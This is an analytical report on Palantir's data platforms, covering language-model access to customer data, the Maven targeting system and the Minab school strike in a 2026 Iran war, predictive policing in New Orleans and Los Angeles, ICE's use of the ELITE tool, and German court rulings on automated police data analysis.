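In 2023 Palantir released its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects language models to customers' data. AIP and Gotham both rely on an object model and access rules like those that came out of the CIA pilots, though *The Datafication of War* (2026), a report on Palantir by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, treats them as separate products.

A language model in this design can answer questions about the databases without having its own copy of them. An analyst types a question, the model turns it into searches for objects and links, and the software returns only what that analyst has permission to see. The model then writes an answer from the results. In the example of the September 11 plane tickets, an analyst could ask who else had booked with Atta's phone number. If the analyst had no access to the airline's records, the model would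 get nothing from them either.

The access rules limit what the model can use but don't ensure that its answer is correct. The model may leave out a record or misread one, and an analyst who reads only the summary may not notice. Palantir's founders had argued that people often sense a connection in scattered data before they can explain it. Sensing such a connection is harder when a model has already filtered the details.

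In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models through Palantir's platform. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that Claude became part of Maven, the military's AI targeting system, at about the same time. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work after a dispute over permitted uses and turned to OpenAI and others.

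### Where Maven came from

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage using computer vision, software that recognizes things in images. Palantir later developed it into the Maven Smart System under a contract that Air Force Times puts at $1.3 billion.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Palantir built the current system on top of Gotham, so its way of joining many sources into one picture comes from the software that CIA analysts tried out. The image recognition and the original aim of finding targets come from the Pentagon's project.

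Palantir's founders had left it to analysts using the early software to decide who was a suspect, while Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and propose weapons. A human still has to approve each strike. Claude seems to have had a smaller part, which Albergotti describes as scanning and summarizing documents. Klare describes the combined system as generating and ranking target lists, but does not separate Claude's work from the rest.

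### Speed in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. The White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

These numbers are good evidence that the military could plan and carry out strikes very quickly, but they don't show that it chose the right targets. If an officer needs an hour to check one target properly, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 officers a full eight-hour shift. The military had picked many fixed targets long before the war, so it could have spread this work over months, but only if someone kept the old entries up to date.

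Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July the head of US Central Command was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on in late November.

There is little evidence on accuracy. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early military AI use in Somalia for Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, found that civilian harm rose and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes can change for other reasons. A US military spokesperson had earlier said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The military's main targeting system is built on software that Palantir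 sold partly on its audit trail, yet without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare them with strikes that didn't.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The school stood inside the walls of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The building had once been part of the base, but the Iranians had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade earlier.

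Early accounts blamed people. Albergotti's sources said in March that the compound was probably on a target list that US analysts had built over decades, and that human reviewers missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. They thought AI might have caught the mistake, since even an internet search would have turned up the school. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the people who developed targets never learned this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the office that was updating the military's lists of protected sites.

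Reports in September attributed a larger role to AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators blamed reliance on AI-assisted targeting as well as old intelligence. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) named Palantir's system and also cited cuts to civilian-protection staff. In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site.

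The September reports probably deserve more weight than the March ones, because they describe the findings of an investigation. But they are secondhand, and the Pentagon had not released those findings by late November. The two explanations could both be true. If the compound was on an old list that someone had loaded into Maven, the software could have recommended it because of that human error, and reviewers could have trusted the recommendation because it came from Maven.

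Even if Maven did recommend the school, the software may have worked as designed and picked it because of a wrong record. But one analyst knew something that colleagues elsewhere needed and never saw, which is the problem Palantir set out to solve after September 11. It is not known whether the analyst's finding was in any database that Maven could search. If it was, the software or its users failed to bring it up, but otherwise no search could have found it.

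According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believes a person made the final decision at Minab. That matters for legal responsibility, but it offers little reassurance if the person had only a short time to decide and relied on the same outdated record.

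Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He said militaries rarely get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them. Palantir may have noticed demand for such protection. By November, its sales pitch had begun to focus on it, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

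## What later deployments and court rulings add to the surveillance debate

Palantir answers the charge that it enables surveillance largely by pointing to the controls that came out of the CIA pilots. The company says that it neither collects nor sells personal data, that customers control their own data, and that access controls and audit trails protect civil liberties. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) added that each customer's copy of the software is legally and technically separate, so contracts with many departments do not create one giant database. It also said that its platforms permanently log every interaction, which would include the searches that the 2013 manual did not mention. Palantir conceded that customers can misuse any software, but said that its logs help investigators detect misuse.

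The foundation (EFF) replied that it objects to agents now being able to search many databases through one interface, which gives them much the same power as a single database would. It said it had never accused Palantir of building a single database. Critics also argue that customers can switch controls off, and that logs protect people only if someone independent reads them.

The two sides mostly agree on what the software does but disagree on how much its controls help when the problem is the agency using it.

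### A free program in New Orleans

In February 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave New Orleans free use of Palantir's software. James Carville, a Democratic strategist and paid Palantir adviser, says the project was entirely his idea. Type Investigations (2018), a newsroom whose findings ran in The Verge, published the fullest account.

The police combined their records on gangs, ballistics, probation and parole with jailhouse phone calls and emergency calls. They added field interview cards, on which officers recorded encounters with people they had not necessarily arrested. The police chief judged officers partly by how many cards they filled out, and officers produced more than 70,000 in 2011 and 2012.

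Jeff Asher, who had joined the police from the CIA, ran the analysis from 2013 to 2015. After a shooting, he used Palantir to find people connected to the victim, much as an intelligence analyst would work outward from a known terrorist. The city eventually listed about 3,900 people, or 1 percent of its population, whom it thought most likely to shoot someone or be shot.

Asher told a Palantir conference in 2014 that the method could identify 30 to 40 percent of shooting victims. If 400 people are shot in a year and 140 of them are on the list, someone on the list is about 50 times as likely to be shot as someone who isn't. Even so, more than 96 percent of the people on the list would not be shot that year. Such a list could be very useful for offering people help, but being on it is a poor reason to treat someone as a suspect. Asher's figure may also be too high, because the city built the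 list from past shootings and he did not say whether he had tested it on new ones.

The city planned to use the list for both purposes. It called people in, warned them that it would prosecute any new offense to the fullest, and offered them training and jobs. Of the 308 people who attended through March 2017, 32 found work through the program and nine completed paid work experience. Meanwhile, prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members in 16 months. Carville credited the project with cutting murders by about a third, but an evaluation found that the targeted neighborhoods had no statistically significant drop coinciding with the program's start.

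Palantir disputed parts of this account. Stanley (2018) reports in *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing* that Courtney Bowman, one of the company's civil liberties engineers, told the ACLU that the project involved no bulk collection of social media and no statistical models. An e-mail from 2016 partly supports Bowman. When a police analyst asked for help giving people numerical risk scores, Bowman objected that an opaque score would replace human judgment with false certainty. Because Bowman wrote this privately, before the press knew about the program, it is better evidence of good intentions than a public statement.

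Despite good intentions, the work received little oversight. The mayor's office, the city attorney and the police seem to have been the only city bodies that knew about it. The city council's president had never heard of it, because it was a gift and did not have to go through public purchasing. Even a perfect audit trail would not have helped a defense lawyer who didn't know the software existed. In one alleged gang member's case, the government gave the defense more than 60,000 pages of evidence, none of which mentioned Palantir, according to a source familiar with the trial.

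Stanley had heard about the program at a conference, so it was not strictly secret. He argues that police should need a council vote before acquiring surveillance technology, because busy council members can't be expected to follow specialist conferences. The city declined to renew the agreement in March 2018, two weeks after the story came out. The mayor's office said the police no longer used the software in daily operations.

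### Points in Los Angeles

Type Investigations found that the Los Angeles Police Department got Palantir's software through a private police foundation, which avoided the public purchasing process. The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the department between 2013 and 2015, interviewing about 75 people and watching officers and analysts at work. Her *Big Data Surveillance* (2017) is more useful than testimonials or sales documents because it records what users did with the software over a long period.

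Officers and analysts could search arrest records, field interview cards and license plate readings together. In some areas, the police also ranked people by points. A person got five points each for a violent criminal record, gang membership, and being on parole or probation, plus one point for every recent police contact. Five stops that turned up nothing therefore counted as much as a violent record. Because officers watched for people with high scores, a high score led to more stops, which raised the score again.

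Brayne also found that the network displays could include people who had never had contact with the police, because they shared an address, a car or a phone number with someone who had. This fairly strongly supports the critics' claim that joining data creates a new power. An officer could always have looked up a suspect's sister, but would rarely have had time to look up everyone connected to every suspect.

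Access controls would not have prevented any of this, since the officers were authorized and the points followed department policy. The scoring ended because of a review by the department's inspector general, who found in 2019 that officers had chosen and tracked people inconsistently. The department dropped the program that spring but was still using Palantir's search software in 2020. The review supports both sides of the argument. Records of how officers had used the system proved valuable, as Palantir says they are, but only after someone outside the chain of command read them.

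### Immigration enforcement

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has been a Palantir customer since the Obama administration, at first mainly for investigations of smuggling and drug trafficking. A newer Palantir tool, ELITE, shows officers the likely addresses of people they may want to deport. It uses data from the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, and some from other departments. Palantir says the tool is for finding specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and that it also helps officers see when someone has a legal right to stay.

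EFF cites sworn testimony in Oregon that agents used ELITE to decide where to carry out sweeps, drawing on information that included records from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. A leaked user guide for "Special Operations" told operators to turn off filters to see every target in a dataset.

Palantir's description and the testimony may both be accurate. If 40 people on a list live in one apartment complex, agents can use a tool for finding each of them to decide where to conduct a raid. The guide is harder to reconcile with Palantir's description, although nobody has reported how often agents followed it. The audit log presumably recorded each time an operator turned the filters off, but it would have shown an employee following instructions. Logs help catch officers who break the agency's rules, but they are much less useful when people object to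 the rules themselves.

The evidence is weaker for some other accusations. EFF now accepts that Palantir does not work for Customs and Border Protection, the separate border agency. Palantir denies having built a database of protesters. EFF points to an officer who threatened to add protesters' faces to a "nice little database", but the threat does not show that Palantir was involved in such a database.

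A similar dispute concerns data sharing across the government. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that Palantir would be central to a White House plan for agencies to share more data, which raised fears of a master list of Americans. Karp called the report "ridiculous", with an expletive, according to The Intercept. Palantir says nobody has asked it to build such a list. Keeping each customer's system separate helps prevent accidental sharing, but it does not stop two agencies from sharing by agreement, which is how ICE got data from the health department.

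The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) complains that Palantir has never named the law that lets ICE use Medicaid records. In December 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in a lawsuit brought by states that ICE could receive addresses and other basic details from Medicaid but not, for the time being, medical information. Palantir was still defending its ICE work in March 2026, and EFF wants it to end the contract.

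*As Palantir's Role in Government Grows, So Does the Need*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that Palantir disclose its high-risk contracts and that lawmakers attach safeguards to them. The second proposal seems more promising, because a company that depends on an agency's business has a reason not to police that agency.

### What the German court decided

The German state of Hesse passed a law in 2018 that let its police analyze data with hessenDATA, an adapted version of Gotham. They used it thousands of times a year. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law but had not yet used it. In February 2023, Germany's highest court found that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their personal data.

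In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that automated analysis helps prevent serious crime and can be lawful. But it found that the analysis intrudes on people's rights separately from the original collection of the data, because joining records can reveal things that no single record contains and can come close to a full profile of a person. The ruling gives legal force to what is essentially the critics' argument about joining data.

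The judges then made the conditions for using the software depend on how intrusive the analysis is.

| What the law allows | When police may do it |
|---|---|
| Analysis of almost any data by almost any method | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty |
| Less intrusive analysis | An identifiable danger of fairly serious crime, or a weaker sign of danger if something especially weighty is at stake |
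| Analysis that reveals no more than officers could find slowly by hand, or that only maps dangerous places | Use that respects the purpose for which police collected the data |

An identifiable danger means, roughly, that facts already point to a particular kind of crime by particular people. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg allowed the most intrusive kind of analysis without requiring such a danger. They set almost no limits on data or methods, and treated witnesses and bystanders the same as suspects.

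Hesse's police told the court that they ran an analysis only after a crime or a suspected crime. The judges found this insufficient. They also dismissed the point that the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist yet, because they were judging what the law permitted. By the same reasoning, a supplier's access controls could not make up for a law that is too broad, since the police could change the settings.

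The court struck down Hamburg's provision and let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023, under strict conditions. Officers had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime and expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and could not include data from wiretaps, undercover investigators or informants.

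German legislators took the ruling as a guide to what they could still do. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new state and federal laws, two of which already face constitutional complaints. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister promised a legal basis for that state's system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria and Hesse both use Palantir's software. Hesse's revised law is back before the court, where Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) submitted a statement for Germany's best-known hacker association. The statement, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, covers whether anyone can audit such a system.

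In April 2026, the German federal government proposed letting the federal police forces use automated analysis too, and search the internet for matches to faces and other biometric data. dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026) reports that the Bundestag first debated the bills in July. It does not appear to have held a final vote. The government has not chosen a supplier. heise online's *Phantom Palantir* reports that the government plans to combine separate modules, partly because of worries about depending on American technology.

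Critics think the federal bills repeat old mistakes. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that the part on criminal investigations sets low thresholds and does not require a judge's approval. GFF (2026), a civil rights group that successfully challenged Hesse's old law, warns that the bills would allow Gotham without any rules to protect police data from errors, leaks or misuse. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that permanently pooling police data is a serious intrusion even before anyone runs a search, because the pool includes victims and witnesses and has no time limits. If the court accepted that argument, rules about who may search would no longer be enough, and the police would have to justify putting each kind of record into the pool.

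### Where technical controls do not reach

Access controls and logs apply to a customer's users but do not restrict what Palantir's own staff offer to do for a client. In late 2010, Palantir employees worked with two smaller security companies, HBGary Federal and Berico Technologies, on proposals for a law firm. One was for Bank of America, which feared that WikiLeaks was about to publish its documents. The proposal suggested feeding WikiLeaks forged documents to discredit it, attacking its computers, and pressuring the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who supported it. The other, for the US Chamber of Commerce, suggested similar tactics against the Chamber's critics.

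Hackers from the group Anonymous published HBGary Federal's e-mails in February 2011. Karp apologized to Greenwald and to the progressive groups named in the plans, and cut ties with HBGary Federal. Palantir put one engineer on leave and later let him return. The Chamber denied knowing about the proposals, and there is no sign that anyone carried them out.

This was one pitch by a few employees, and the company acted quickly once it became public. But the public learned of it only because hackers stole another company's e-mails. Bowman, by contrast, privately objected to risk scores in New Orleans. The two cases suggest that Palantir has employees who take civil liberties seriously and has had others who did not, so how well the people a customer targets are protected may depend on who works on the account.

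A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. In 2026, Anthropic sought safeguards against the Pentagon using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the Pentagon had refused. Defense Secretary Hegseth then labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and the company sued.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about how their dispute started, and Palantir may have played a part. A Pentagon official said Palantir had reported that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denies discussing specific operations with Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

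Karp told Mathews (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*, that the Pentagon had no plans to use these products on Americans. He wants technology companies to agree on limits for domestic uses of AI, but wants the military to have "wide license" abroad because he expects China, Russia and Iran to build the same tools anyway. If the Pentagon had no such plans, a written ban on domestic use would have done little to restrict it. Its officials could answer that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide which lawful uses to allow. That argument is serious, but it leaves the public relying on US law for protection, and the law may permit a good deal of surveillance.

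Karp's distinction between surveillance at home and abroad is also hard to maintain. Palantir's staff described their work in war zones when they first pitched the New Orleans police. Intercepts of foreigners' messages, like the ones British analysts loaded into Palantir from XKEYSCORE, also include messages from Americans who write to them. ICE is the obvious place for the domestic limits that Karp says he supports, but Mathews reports no specific limit that Karp would accept there.

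### What the CIA's money explains

Some critics attribute all of this to the CIA's early sponsorship. The best evidence for their view is the software's link analysis, which suited the CIA's analysts during the pilots and which a former CIA employee later used on shooting victims in New Orleans. Although Thiel could pay for engineers, he could not buy access to those analysts.

In-Q-Tel's money explains much less, since it was small next to what Thiel and other private investors put in. In-Q-Tel has also backed many companies that never became important to police or immigration officers, so its support alone isn't enough to make a company important to them. The CIA had no known part in the New Orleans agreement, which came from a political strategist and a mayor who wanted to reduce murders.

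Police in New Orleans and Hesse used software with the same CIA history. The New Orleans council didn't know the police were using it, while in Hesse, after the ruling, officers had to justify every analysis in writing and leave out wiretaps. The law can explain this difference, but the CIA's sponsorship can't, since it was common to both cases. The comparison is imperfect because Hesse's police had also used the software for years under a law that turned out to be unconstitutional.

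Governments can, however, change the law to permit the software. Type Investigations reported that Denmark's parliament had to pass an exemption from European data protection rules before the country's police and intelligence services could buy a Palantir system in 2016. Palantir's political influence, which has grown well beyond its ties to the CIA, is therefore relevant to the debate.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that Palantir had hired veterans of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress. Former congressman Mike Gallagher runs its defense business. President Trump made Gregory Barbaccia, Palantir's former head of intelligence and investigations, the federal chief information officer, and nominated Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Karp, for a senior State Department post. Thiel is a longtime mentor of Vice President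 JD Vance. Palantir spent more on lobbying than Northrop Grumman in one quarter.

The Tech Transparency Project criticizes the industry, but most of these appointments are on the public record. They show that Palantir now has far more ways to influence Washington than it did in 2005, but not that any official steered a contract to the company. A company that sells to the government also has good reasons to hire people who understand it.
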